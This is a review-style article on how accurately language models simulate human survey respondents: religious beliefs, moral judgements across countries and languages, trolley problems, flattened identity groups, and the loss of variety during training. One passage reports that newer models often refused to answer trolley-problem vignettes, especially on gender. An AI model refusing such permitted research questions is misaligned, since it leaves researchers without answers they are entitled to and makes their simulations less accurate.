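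Shi and Haupt trace part of the problem to how models simulate specialists. The models seem to give people who work in the same area of philosophy much the same views, as if every philosopher of religion believed in God. A person's specialism does tell us something about their views, but specialists often disagree with one another. Shi and Haupt checked their findings against the 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers. They also fine-tuned a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that this only partly reduced the excess correlation.

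The general public may be even harder to simulate in this respect than philosophers, who are trained to make their views consistent. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) found that 28 models linked beliefs too closely when they simulated ordinary Americans. Such a simulation would probably leave out many of the people Smith and colleagues surveyed, such as the 79% of Americans with no particular religion who believe in a soul and the 19% of atheists who think there is something spiritual beyond the natural world.

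### Beliefs missing from these tests

None of these studies reports how accurately models simulate belief in heaven, hell, rebirth or karma. Shankar and colleagues used Pew questionnaires that cover many religious beliefs and practices, but they combine all the answers into a single distance. Malone and colleagues likewise give one score for the many religious topics that Debate.org users argued about. The importance of God is the only belief with separate results for different countries, and those results come from three small models.

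Coverage of religions is just as uneven. No study here includes a persona who follows an African traditional religion, an indigenous religion of the Americas or a Chinese folk religion. The evidence on Muslims comes mostly from 16 Americans, some Indians in a test of two very small models, and the profiles from Indonesia and Malaysia. It includes no survey from the Arab world, Iran, Turkey or Pakistan. The simulated philosophers are a poor guide to how models handle Buddhist or Islamic philosophy, because the profession's best-known survey began in 2009 with departments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand.

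Researchers could easily close some of these gaps with existing surveys. Chinese universities have asked thousands of people about graves, fengshui, incense and auspicious days. Researchers could give a model the profile of someone who reports no religion and ask it to predict these practices as well as the importance of God. Since the model's training data may include the published national totals, a harder test would be to predict which of the many Chinese people without a formal religion believe in fengshui.

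## Simulated moral judgements across cultures and languages

Surveys cover moral judgements in more detail than beliefs about the afterlife. The WVS and the similar European Values Study ask people to rate the same actions from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) used 13 of these questions to test whether a model's moral judgements vary with the language of the question in the same way that people's judgements vary between countries.

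GPT-4o mini answered each question ten times in every language the surveys had used, and its answers were averaged. For countries with several languages, the averages were weighted by each language's share of the interviews, so Switzerland's score is 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian. The prompts contained no persona, so the study tests whether language alone can bring a model's default answers closer to local opinion.

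### Different answers, wrong distances

The model's answers varied by language but didn't reproduce the moral differences between countries. In a hypothetical example, people in countries A, B and C might rate divorce 8, 7 and 3 on average, while the model answers 6, 8 and 7 in their languages.

| Pair of countries | Distance between people | Distance between the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
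| A and C | 5 | 1 |
| B and C | 4 | 1 |

The model gives a different answer in each language, but its answers make country C look much like the other countries, even though its people disagree with them most. Vicario and colleagues found a similar pattern across their 13 questions. Distances between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world mostly shrank in the model's answers, while distances within each group tended to grow slightly. The answers were closest to real opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries.

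The method causes some of this shrinkage. A country's simulated score depends only on its languages, so Egypt, Lebanon and Morocco, which all answered in Arabic, get the same score. In Kenya, 86% of the interviews were in English, so its simulated score is based mostly on the same English responses as Britain's. But this can't explain why countries with no language in common also moved closer together.

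The errors differed by topic. GPT-4o mini condemned tax evasion, bribery, fare dodging and false benefit claims in nearly every language, more strictly than most populations do. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers stayed within the range typical of WEIRD countries, and these questions account for most of the shrinkage. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers on it varied widely and were often near the middle of the scale. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model interprets the term differently in different languages.

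The paper contradicts itself on whether the model is more or less permissive than non-Western populations about matters such as abortion and divorce. One passage describes the model as more restrictive, but others place its answers near those of WEIRD countries, whose people are more permissive. The second account fits the rest of the paper better, but the only clear finding is that the model understates the variation between countries.

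### What earlier models knew about moral norms

Naming the country in an English prompt is an older approach. Ramezani and Xu (2023) used it in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* to test GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 19 World Values Survey topics in 55 countries. They compared the probabilities of opposite endings to a sentence, such as "In [Country] getting a divorce is always justifiable" and "never justifiable". The moral score was log(P₊/P₋), averaged over five pairs of endings, where P₊ is the probability of the approving ending and P₋ that of the disapproving one. A positive score means the model tended to give the approving endings a higher probability.

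GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the survey averages, compared with 0.85 for a set of less contentious norms rated by English speakers. Even 0.41 may overstate how well the model captures differences between countries, because the calculation pools all topics and countries. People everywhere condemn violence more than divorce, so a model that reproduced this ranking would get a positive correlation even if it gave every country the same scores.

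The models were more accurate for rich Western countries than for others. GPT-3 overstated how acceptable people outside the rich West find abortion, suicide, political violence and a man beating his wife, and it understated how acceptable people in rich Western countries find homosexuality and divorce. Ramezani and Xu warn that such errors could lead a model to produce stereotypes. Further training on survey data improved the estimates across countries but made the models less accurate about English speakers' norms.

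### Moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, describes the broader concerns behind people's judgements, which questions about single actions don't show. It groups these concerns into foundations that each culture develops in its own way. The current version has six: care for others, equality, proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Its questionnaire has 36 statements, six for each foundation, and people rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5.

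Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, compared models' estimates of moral values in 48 nations with survey answers from more than 90,000 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies and especially poor for the Middle East. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, from the same project, reports that GPT models overestimated how much people value care and underestimated how much they value purity. Some of these models also overestimated overall moral concern in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Since purity is the moral foundation most closely tied to religion, a researcher who relied on these estimates would probably understate a major source of moral judgement in devout societies.

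Describing a person's values to a model may work better than naming a country. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) built personas from ten traits measured by the World Values Survey (WVS), including religiosity, national pride, trust and views on gender equality. They created a persona for every combination of trait levels, 93,312 in all, and had a model answer the moral foundations questionnaire as each one.

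Scores for loyalty, authority and purity depended clearly on the persona's traits. National pride best predicted loyalty, and religiosity best predicted purity. Scores for care, equality and proportionality varied much less between personas. This fits moral foundations theory, which holds that loyalty, authority and purity bind groups together, while care and fairness protect individuals.

However, Greco and colleagues compared these moral scores with another model's judgement of which traits go with which foundations, not with real people's answers to the questionnaire. Two models can both link religiosity with purity and still exaggerate how much religious people value it. The personas also include combinations that hardly exist, such as very religious people who find everything justifiable. The study does show that a model responds to religiosity when the persona states it. Researchers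 could use the existing survey data to test whether stating religiosity would correct the underestimate of purity.

### What makes a family ideal

People often can't say exactly how much each consideration influences their judgements. Researchers can work this out with factorial survey experiments, also called vignette experiments, in which people rate short descriptions (vignettes) that vary several features independently. If families with good communication get an average rating of 7 and otherwise similar families with poor communication get 5, good communication adds two points to the average rating.

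In *AI as Respondent*, Peng, Aassve and Cavalli used vignette experiments to study family ideals among 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States. They gave the same vignettes and instructions to GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek, with personas based on real respondents' profiles. They ran DeepSeek in both English and Chinese and counted it as two models, for a total of five.

The models mostly ranked the considerations in the right order. Like the human respondents, they gave higher ratings to families with better communication, more respect in the community and higher income. But they gave too much weight to harmony and respect, and did not reproduce a difference between men's and women's responses. Their ratings also varied too little, with a variance of 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people. The standard deviation of the models' ratings was therefore between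 0.65 and 0.94 times that of people's.

A model can rank people's values correctly and still get the trade-offs between them wrong. Suppose people value respect at 1.0 points and a higher income at 0.9, while a model assigns them 2.0 and 0.9. People value the two almost equally, but the model rates respect more than twice as highly as a higher income. A ministry that used the model to judge whether families care more about income support or community programmes would get bad advice.

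### Trolley problems in 107 languages

The best-known moral vignettes are trolley problems, in which someone must choose who dies in an unavoidable accident. The Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, replaced the trolley with a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) turned the experiment into 460 written vignettes. In one, the model chooses whether the car should save a boy or an elderly man, with everything else about the two sides equal. They translated the vignettes into 107 languages with Google Translate, presented each with the options in both orders, and tested 19 models without personas.

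For each model, they calculated how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of higher status over those of lower status. This gives six shares between 0 and 1. The misalignment score is the straight-line distance between the model's six shares and the human ones:

MIS = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²]

Here m is the model's share and h is the human share. The score ranges from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. A gap of 0.245 on every dimension gives a score of 0.6, and only three of the 19 models, all from the Llama family, scored below that. GPT-4o mini, which Vicario and colleagues tested, did worst. It tended to make the same choice every time, such as always saving humans over pets, while people's choices were mixed.

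Jin and colleagues found no general penalty for less widely spoken languages. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.54 in Arabic and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. This pattern differs from the Western advantage on questions about abortion and divorce, perhaps because people write much less about whom a car should hit. But similar scores across languages can all be poor, and they don't show whether a model preserves the differences between countries.

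Moral preferences differ widely between countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists Moral Machine results on a scale where 0 is the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 is the strongest. For saving more lives rather than fewer, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's score does not mean that Japanese participants had no such preference. A model that applied one moderate preference everywhere could come fairly close to each country and still miss these differences between countries.

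### What later work adds

Models' choices in moral dilemmas also depend on trivial details of the prompt. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could greatly affect the answers, and concludes that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Jin and colleagues had reduced this problem by reversing the options. When they paraphrased the vignettes for two Llama models, at least four of five versions received the same answer in 76% of cases. This consistency supports their broad comparisons more than it supports claims about one model's preference on a single dimension.

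According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models have come closer to average human preferences but still give nearly uniform answers where people are divided.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to bring models' moral judgements closer to those of people in 20 countries without retraining the models. Describing a country's values in the prompt barely helped. For Phi-4, it lowered the misalignment score from 0.454 to 0.452. The researchers then combined the answers of four personas per country (a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and a national average) and pulled each decision towards the earlier ones for that country. This lowered Phi-4's score to 0.346, and six of the seven models improved by 10% to 24%.

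Little of this improvement seems to come from knowledge of the country. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the method lowered the score by about 0.09, but using the wrong country's personas raised it by only 0.003 at most. For a model twice that size, the wrong personas raised it by about 0.02. Dao-Sy and colleagues note that less extreme decisions improve the score. Averaging several personas makes a model's decisions less extreme whichever country the personas come from, so it can improve the score even if the model hasn't learned how Japan differs from Mexico.

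### When an accurate answer conflicts with human rights

A faithful simulation has to reproduce some opinions that few developers would want a model to express. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that 91% of New Zealanders said in the WVS that a man beating his wife is never justified, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A simulation in which every Tajik said this was never justified would be badly wrong.

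Zhou and colleagues tested whether less Western models conflict more with human rights. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen answered World Values Survey questions, and three models judged by majority vote whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the regional charters for South-East Asia, the Arab world and Africa. The majority verdict matched the human verdict on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, and most errors were in cases that had also divided the human judges.

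Under the Universal Declaration, the judges flagged 11.9% of GPT-4's answers, 13.9% of GPT-3.5's, 14.0% of Qwen's, 14.7% of Llama-3's and 15.6% of BLOOM's. BLOOM's and Qwen's answers least resembled those of WEIRD countries. Zhou and colleagues conclude that wider cultural representation brings a greater risk of discriminatory views.

The numbers support this only weakly. GPT-3.5, which the paper calls the most WEIRD of the five models, did almost exactly as well as Qwen, and it had more violations than BLOOM under all three regional charters. The models also differ in age, size and safety training, so comparing them can't show that cultural representation caused the differences.

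The method also counts some descriptions as violations. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in "this country's elections", and the judges flagged the answer as a breach of political rights. But that answer reports a breach without approving of it, whereas Llama-3 and BLOOM endorsed a view when they agreed that a man who can't father children "is not a real man". The models were given no persona, so that agreement was their default answer and not an attempt to simulate anyone.

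Much of the conflict disappears once the task is clear. If a user asks what share of Tajiks say that wife-beating is never justified, the accurate answer is 23%. If a researcher asks for 100 synthetic respondents from Tajikistan, about 23 should say "never". If someone asks the model whether beating one's wife is justified, it can say no, in Tajik as well as in English. These answers are consistent with one another, and a charity planning a campaign against domestic violence needs the first two to be accurate. (What values a model should express when it speaks for itself is a separate question.)

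Training a model to avoid offensive answers can make its simulations less accurate. Jin and colleagues found that newer models often refused to answer trolley problems, especially on sensitive topics such as gender. When they altered four models to refuse less, the models' choices came closer to people's. But models that readily voice harsh opinions can also be inaccurate. GPT-3, for example, overestimated support for wife-beating outside the rich West. Only a comparison with survey data can show whether a population holds the harsh views a model attributes to it.

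Describing a view and endorsing it are harder to separate in practice. People can share a synthetic respondent's first-person answer without mentioning the persona, and it then reads as the model's own view. Reporting the results as shares of a population reduces this risk and also shows the 23% who disagree.

People can also treat an accurate description of moral judgements as a rule. Participants in the Moral Machine experiment tended to save executives over homeless people, but this doesn't justify building a car that does the same. Dao-Sy and colleagues give the example of a content moderator who asks a model whether a post mocking a religion should stay up. The moderator could learn from a good simulation how many people in the country would want the post removed. More accurate simulation can't settle whether the majority should decide, because that is a question about rights.

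## Lost variety and exaggerated differences in simulated populations

Some studies find that models flatten groups, making the members of each group too alike, and others find that models caricature groups, making them too different from one another. A model can do both at the same time. Lost variety within groups can also look like exaggerated differences between them, as the stereotyping index of Chen and colleagues showed.

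### How lost variety makes identity look decisive

Suppose people in two equally large countries rate how justifiable divorce is. The average rating is 4 in one country and 6 in the other, and the standard deviation within each is 3. The variance is 1 between the countries and 9 within them, so country explains 10% of the total variance.

If a model gets both countries' averages right but cuts the standard deviation within each country to 1, country explains 50% of the variance in the simulated answers. If the answers follow bell curves, a random person from the stricter country is more accepting of divorce than a random person from the other country about 32% of the time in reality, but only 8% of the time in the simulation.

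| Population | Country averages | Standard deviation within countries | Variation explained by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4 and 6 | 3 | 10% |
| Model that loses variety within countries | 4 and 6 | 1 | 50% |
| Model that loses this variety and halves the gap | 4.5 and 5.5 | 1 | 20% |
| Model that only doubles the gap | 3 and 7 | 3 | 31% |

The stereotyping index would be positive for all three models, although only the last one exaggerates the difference between the countries. One model halves the gap between the countries' averages, yet country still explains twice as much of the variation as it does among real people. To tell these errors apart, a study has to report the gap between averages and the spread within groups separately.

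*Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, an early study, used ChatGPT to simulate how 7,530 Americans rated social and political groups from 0 to 100. Every average rating was within one standard deviation of the human average. But simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and the answers within each party varied too little.

Bisbee and colleagues also measured how much more warmly partisans rated their own side than the other. Among real people, this gap was 7.8 points wider than in 2012, with a standard deviation of 31.4. In ChatGPT's simulation, it was 12.5 points wider, with a standard deviation of 16.1. Measured in standard deviations, the increase was 0.25 for people and 0.78 for ChatGPT. The simulated increase was about three times as large by this measure because it was 1.6 times as large in points and the standard deviation was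 only about half as large.

A researcher who planned a survey using ChatGPT's data would calculate that 16 partisans were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, but based on the human data, the survey would need 129.

### Flattened identity groups

Multiple-choice answers can't show how a model describes life as a member of a group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared free-text answers from 3,200 people with those from four models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025, but the models were from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small models based on Llama). The 16 American identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability, but not religion.

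Participants and models answered questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today, or what they thought about immigration. For each group and question, the researchers collected 100 answers from each source. The researchers also asked people to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to, to test whether a simulated member sounded more like a real member or an outsider's imitation.

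Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons per group. On the question about life in America, the simulated answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues think simulated answers resemble outsiders' imitations because online text rarely states its author's identity, and a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind.

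All four models also gave less varied answers than people on every question, by nearly all the measures. Simulated non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while real ones also described disagreements over who counts as non-binary. When answers were sorted into five categories, the GPT models' answers typically fell into only three. This comparison is not quite fair, because people categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised the models'. But measures based on the text itself also showed less variety in the models' answers.

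Wang and colleagues argue that newer models will probably have the same problem because training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, but this reason is doubtful. Training usually penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If 70% of people write one answer and 30% write another, a model that gives the common answer a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, while a model that gives it 95% has a penalty of 0.93, so the penalty favours realistic variety. The later training that turns a model into an assistant is a more likely cause, and all four models had been through some form of it.

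### Partial remedies

Wang and colleagues replaced the label "Black man" with a name more common among Black men, such as Darnell Pierre. This often brought the answers of simulated Black men and women closer to those of real ones, but helped less for White people. They also raised the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, but GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its opinions became as varied as people's.

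For researchers who only want a wide range of ideas, Wang and colleagues recommend personas based on hobbies, habits or politics. These produced at least as many distinct answers as personas based on race or gender, with less risk of implying that identity determines a person's views. GPT-4 sometimes opened its answers with "Hey girl!" when simulating a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when simulating a White man. *A Tale of Two Identities* found the same kind of caricature in 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. These personas emphasised race and used culturally coded language more than those written by humans. Simulated members of a group can therefore share an exaggerated style while expressing only a few different opinions.

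Adding detail to a persona does not reliably make simulated opinions more varied. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, gave seven models 100 open-ended questions from real users and measured how far apart the resulting opinions were. A single sentence naming an occupation provided most of the gain in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location brought no consistent improvement, and opinions from three models became less varied. A higher temperature and instructions to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect. Yao's measure does not show whether the opinions are realistic.

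### Measuring differences between countries

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, developed a measure of how much of the real difference between countries survives in a simulation. For each question, they average the countries' distributions of answers, counting every country equally. They then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country's distribution and this average, and take the mean over all countries and questions. The score is

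preserved divergence = mean divergence in the simulation / mean divergence among people

A score below 100% means the simulation understates differences between countries, and a score above 100% means it exaggerates them.

| Share answering yes in each country | Mean divergence | Preserved divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Real people: 70% and 30% | 0.030 | 100% |
| Simulation: 60% and 40% | 0.007 | 24% |
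| Simulation: 90% and 10% | 0.147 | 484% |

Halving the distance from the average reduces the score to about a quarter, and doubling it raises the score almost fivefold. A score of 500% therefore means that the countries are roughly twice as far apart, not five times.

Chae and colleagues used six WVS questions on topics such as abortion, trust and national pride in Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. They also used a 50-question personality test in Argentina, Australia and India. Four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters simulated 300 people per country with each of three kinds of persona.

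| Persona | Preserved divergence |
|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% |
| One-line description expanded into a short profile | 44–99% |
| Detailed profile | 14–59% |

In every test, naming only the country exaggerated the differences between countries, while detailed profiles reduced them. In a separate exercise, moving every country in the human data 60% of the way to the average left 15% to 16% of the divergence. The most flattened simulation retained a similar share, 14%.

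The detailed profiles would have looked best on the usual accuracy scores. They had the lowest Wasserstein distance in seven of the eight combinations of model and survey, although they reduced the differences between countries the most in all eight. This is possible because those differences are small compared with the models' other errors. Giving every country the average human distribution would erase all the differences, but the resulting error would be only 9% of the models' typical error on the WVS and 2% on the personality test.

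However, the researchers drew the age, religion, politics, values and other traits in the detailed profiles from one fixed list, rather than from each country's population. A simulated Kenyan was therefore as likely to have a given religion as a simulated German. With the same mix of people everywhere, even a perfect model would probably understate the differences between countries. The result is a reason for caution about generic profiles, but it doesn't show that detail itself causes flattening. Profiles drawn from each country's census or survey would be a fairer test.

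The exaggeration under country-only prompts may also arise mainly because the simulated answers lack variety within each country. The prompt asked the model to be "an average human being" from the country, and the model received this same request 300 times. If it answered 5 almost every time for one country and 6 for another, the two distributions would hardly overlap and the score would be high, even though the averages were only one step apart.

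This could explain why Chuyao Wang (2026) found the opposite in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, which used two small models to simulate 685 people from each of 30 countries on 42 questions from the European Social Survey. The main analysis compared country averages, which don't depend on how widely people within a country vary. When the prompt named only the country, the simulated averages had 0.22 times the spread of the human averages. A full profile raised this to 0.28. Within countries, the simulated answers had between 0.57 and 0.61 times the human spread.

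The simulation in Chuyao Wang's study therefore lost more variety between countries than within them. With losses of this size, country differences that explain 10% of the variation among real people would explain only about 2% in the simulation. Lost variety makes identity look decisive only if differences between groups shrink less than differences within groups.

Neither the size of the differences between countries nor Chae and colleagues' score shows whether a simulation places the right countries high or low. One of Chuyao Wang's models ranked countries in roughly the wrong order on 11 of the 42 questions. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation between real and simulated averages was −0.82. The prompt gave a range of numbers without saying which end meant agreement, and labeling the ends in words largely solved the problem. A simulation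 that swapped Sweden and Hungary on this question could still have a preserved divergence of 100%.

### How beliefs hang together

The simulated philosophers showed that a model can link beliefs too closely even if its answers to each question have the right distribution. Studies of the general public have measured the same error.

In the study by Barrie and Cerina, 28 models answered 52 attitude questions as if they were American respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey. One measure is the share of variation in the answers that a single underlying dimension can explain. For 52 equally correlated questions, this share is (1 + 51r)/52, where r is the correlation between any two of them. It is 12% if r is 0.1 and 31% if r is 0.3, so modest increases in correlation can make people look much more ideological.

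The models relied too heavily on this main dimension and missed weaker patterns that cut across it. When Barrie and Cerina compared personas with the same demographic traits, the links between beliefs weakened far more than they did among people with matching traits. Much of the consistency among simulated beliefs therefore came directly from the demographic profiles.

The size of the error varies by model. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min simulated respondents to three American political surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated respondents as among real people. Party affiliation explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in opinion.

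GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, was the most extreme. It made the gap between Democrats and Republicans 2.2 times as wide as it really was, and cut the spread within each party to 0.41 of the human level. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all the questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent, but the two other models answered them separately and also exaggerated the gap.

For the WVS, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. One used personas, and the other, OpinionGPT, used versions of the model trained further on Reddit posts from particular groups. The ten groups included Germans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, women and conservatives.

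Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to 175 questions and how strongly the averages for each pair of questions correlated across groups. They then correlated the simulated pattern with the human one. The result was 0.16 for personas and 0.09 for OpinionGPT, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. OpinionGPT did worse on this measure even though its distributions of answers to individual questions were closer to people's.

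These correlations are between group averages, and correlations between individuals can differ. For example, groups that pray more may also trust the army more, even if the people who pray within each group are no more likely to trust it. Williams and colleagues also tested only one small model, so their exact figures are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

Here too, a simple statistical model can do about as well as the best language model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 language models answer 68 questions about work and organisational change as Lithuanian employees. They scored how well each model reproduced the distributions, correlations and other features of real answers from 263 people. The best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82. This formula draws random answers while preserving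 how often each answer occurs in a sample and how the answers correlate. The real answers of the 100 people whom the models simulated scored 0.89.

The models did not exaggerate every difference. Switching a simulated employee's role between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46. Changing the education level moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44. But the simulated answers showed significant indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, in four of seven cases where people's answers showed none. The copula must be fitted to real answers, so it can't replace a survey of a population that nobody has questioned. Nobody can check a language model's correlations in such a population either.

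### Giving simulated people opinions of their own

The usual remedies for too much consistency can make simulated people erratic. Bang and colleagues found that higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and invented life stories weakened the correlations mainly by adding noise. Real people who answered the same questions again ten days later switched sides 8.1% of the time, while the model Qwen3.8-27B, with these remedies, switched 15% to 18% of the time when it answered twice.

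Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona stable reasons to differ from others in the same party. Their method has four steps.

1. The researchers randomly assign each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of priorities among six values such as tradition and security, and departures from the party line on particular issues. A persona might read that its views on climate policy are somewhat more conservative than those of most people who share its politics. Personas with little interest in politics get more departures, because research on real voters finds that consistent ideology is most common among the politically engaged.
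2. The model gives a probability for every answer.
3. The researchers sharpen these probabilities, so that a persona usually gives the same answer when asked again.
4. They adjust the answers to match known survey totals within each party.

On one of the surveys, Qwen's correlations between unrelated issues were then only 1.10 times the human level, and its personas were almost as consistent over time as real people. In each of the six tests with openly available models, the method reproduced correlations better than every alternative whose personas were about as consistent over time. The remaining error was larger than the difference between two samples of real people. GPT-6.1 Sol benefited less, and a plain instruction to be diverse worked better for it when the researchers had survey totals for each party.

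Nobody has tested the method on religion or outside the United States. To apply it to religion, a researcher could tell a simulated Catholic that they are more accepting of divorce than most Catholics in their country. The method can make the number and consistency of dissenters more realistic, but because it assigns dissent at random, it can't show which Catholics accept divorce, or why. It also needs survey totals for each group, which are often missing for small religious communities.

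### Dissenters and minorities

Lost variety most affects people with unusual views. In the stricter of the two countries above, the average rating of divorce was 4 and the standard deviation was 3. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 16% of people are at 7 or higher. If a model gets the average exactly right but cuts the standard deviation to 1, only 0.1% of its simulated people are at 7 or higher. In a country of 10 million adults, the simulation would include about 13,000 people who readily accept divorce instead of 1.6 million.

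Excess correlation can hide dissent within a religion even when the simulation gets the overall level of support for a view right. Suppose 80% of a population is devout, and a quarter of the devout and half of the others accept divorce. Total acceptance is then 30% of the population, with 20% from the devout and 10% from the others. A simulation in which one in eight of the devout and all of the others accept divorce also gives a total of 30%, but it halves the number of devout people who accept it. A government that used this simulation to plan a divorce law would conclude that support came mainly from outside the religion, when two thirds of it came from inside.

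Adding noise can restore the number of dissenters without creating a stable group of them. In Chuyao Wang's study, 95% of the simulated variation within countries was random variation between runs, so repeating such a survey would produce mostly different dissenters. Follow-up questions to those who had accepted divorce would reveal little about what liberal believers have in common, because the simulation doesn't connect one answer to the next.

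A simulation can lose a minority's distinct views with little effect on national totals. If a religious minority makes up 10% of the population, and 60% of the minority and 20% of everyone else support a policy, total support is 24%. A model that gives the minority the majority's views would produce an estimate of 20%. That four-point error looks acceptable in a national poll, but the estimate for the minority is off by 40 points. Checking the minority estimate requires enough real interviews with members of that group, and a representative national survey of 1,000 people would include only about 100 of them.

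Models may also err by portraying members of a religion as outsiders see them. Researchers could test this with the design that Wang and colleagues used for race, gender and disability. They could ask Hindus in India to answer as Muslims, and Muslims to answer as Hindus, and then check whether a simulated Muslim's answers are closer to those of real Muslims or to those of Hindus answering as Muslims. They could do the same with reformist and traditional members of one religion.

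Wang and colleagues also object to replacing human participants with simulations on grounds that don't depend on accuracy. Others have often spoken for disabled people and marginalised groups and overlooked what they wanted. Even a perfect simulation would leave these groups out of the conversation. They accept simulated answers for some purposes, such as pilot studies or work that would expose participants to distressing material. A ministry could, for example, simulate a religious minority's answers to decide which questions to ask, and then put those questions to members of the minority.

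## How training changes the beliefs a model can simulate

When language models simulate a population, its members agree with one another more than real people do, even though the models learn from text by people who disagree widely. To find out when this variety is lost, researchers have compared versions of the same model saved at different stages of its training. They have also trained models on real survey answers to try to make the simulations more accurate.

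### The stages of training

A model first learns to predict the next word in trillions of words of text, mostly from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The probabilities it assigns to possible continuations roughly match how often such things occur in its training text, as Lyman, Hepner and colleagues explain in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (2025). How often a view appears in that text can differ from the share of people who hold it.

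Next, in instruction tuning, developers collect examples of requests with good responses and train the base model to respond in the same way. A base model given a survey question may write more survey questions, while a tuned model answers it. The training examples often include refusals of harmful requests.

In preference training, the model writes several responses to one request, a person or another model picks the best, and training makes similar responses more likely. This can remove a minority view even if many of the raters hold it. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, a setting called β limits how far training can move the model. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, fully optimised DPO multiplies the model's original odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β at 0.05, that is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, so a 60% preference among raters becomes near-certainty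 in the model. Training usually stops well before this point, but it moves the model in the same direction.

Researchers who want to simulate a population can add one more stage, in which they fine-tune the model on survey answers.

### One model followed through its training

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed one family of models through all of these stages. The family starts with Meta's base model Llama 3.1 70B and includes three versions of Tulu 3, which the research institute AI2 built from it. Ziaei then trained one of these versions further on 100,000 answers to the World Values Survey (WVS).

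The test used 10,000 pairs of a person and a question from Wave 7 of the WVS. Five of the 12 countries were WEIRD (Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States). The others were Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Each persona was a description of about 60 words covering a person's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others, community involvement and position on the two axes of the cultural map. The six questions were about the importance of family, men as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable. None of these questions appeared in the survey training.

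| Latest stage of training | Exact answers matched | Spread ratio, WEIRD countries | Spread ratio, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Practice on tasks with checkable answers | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
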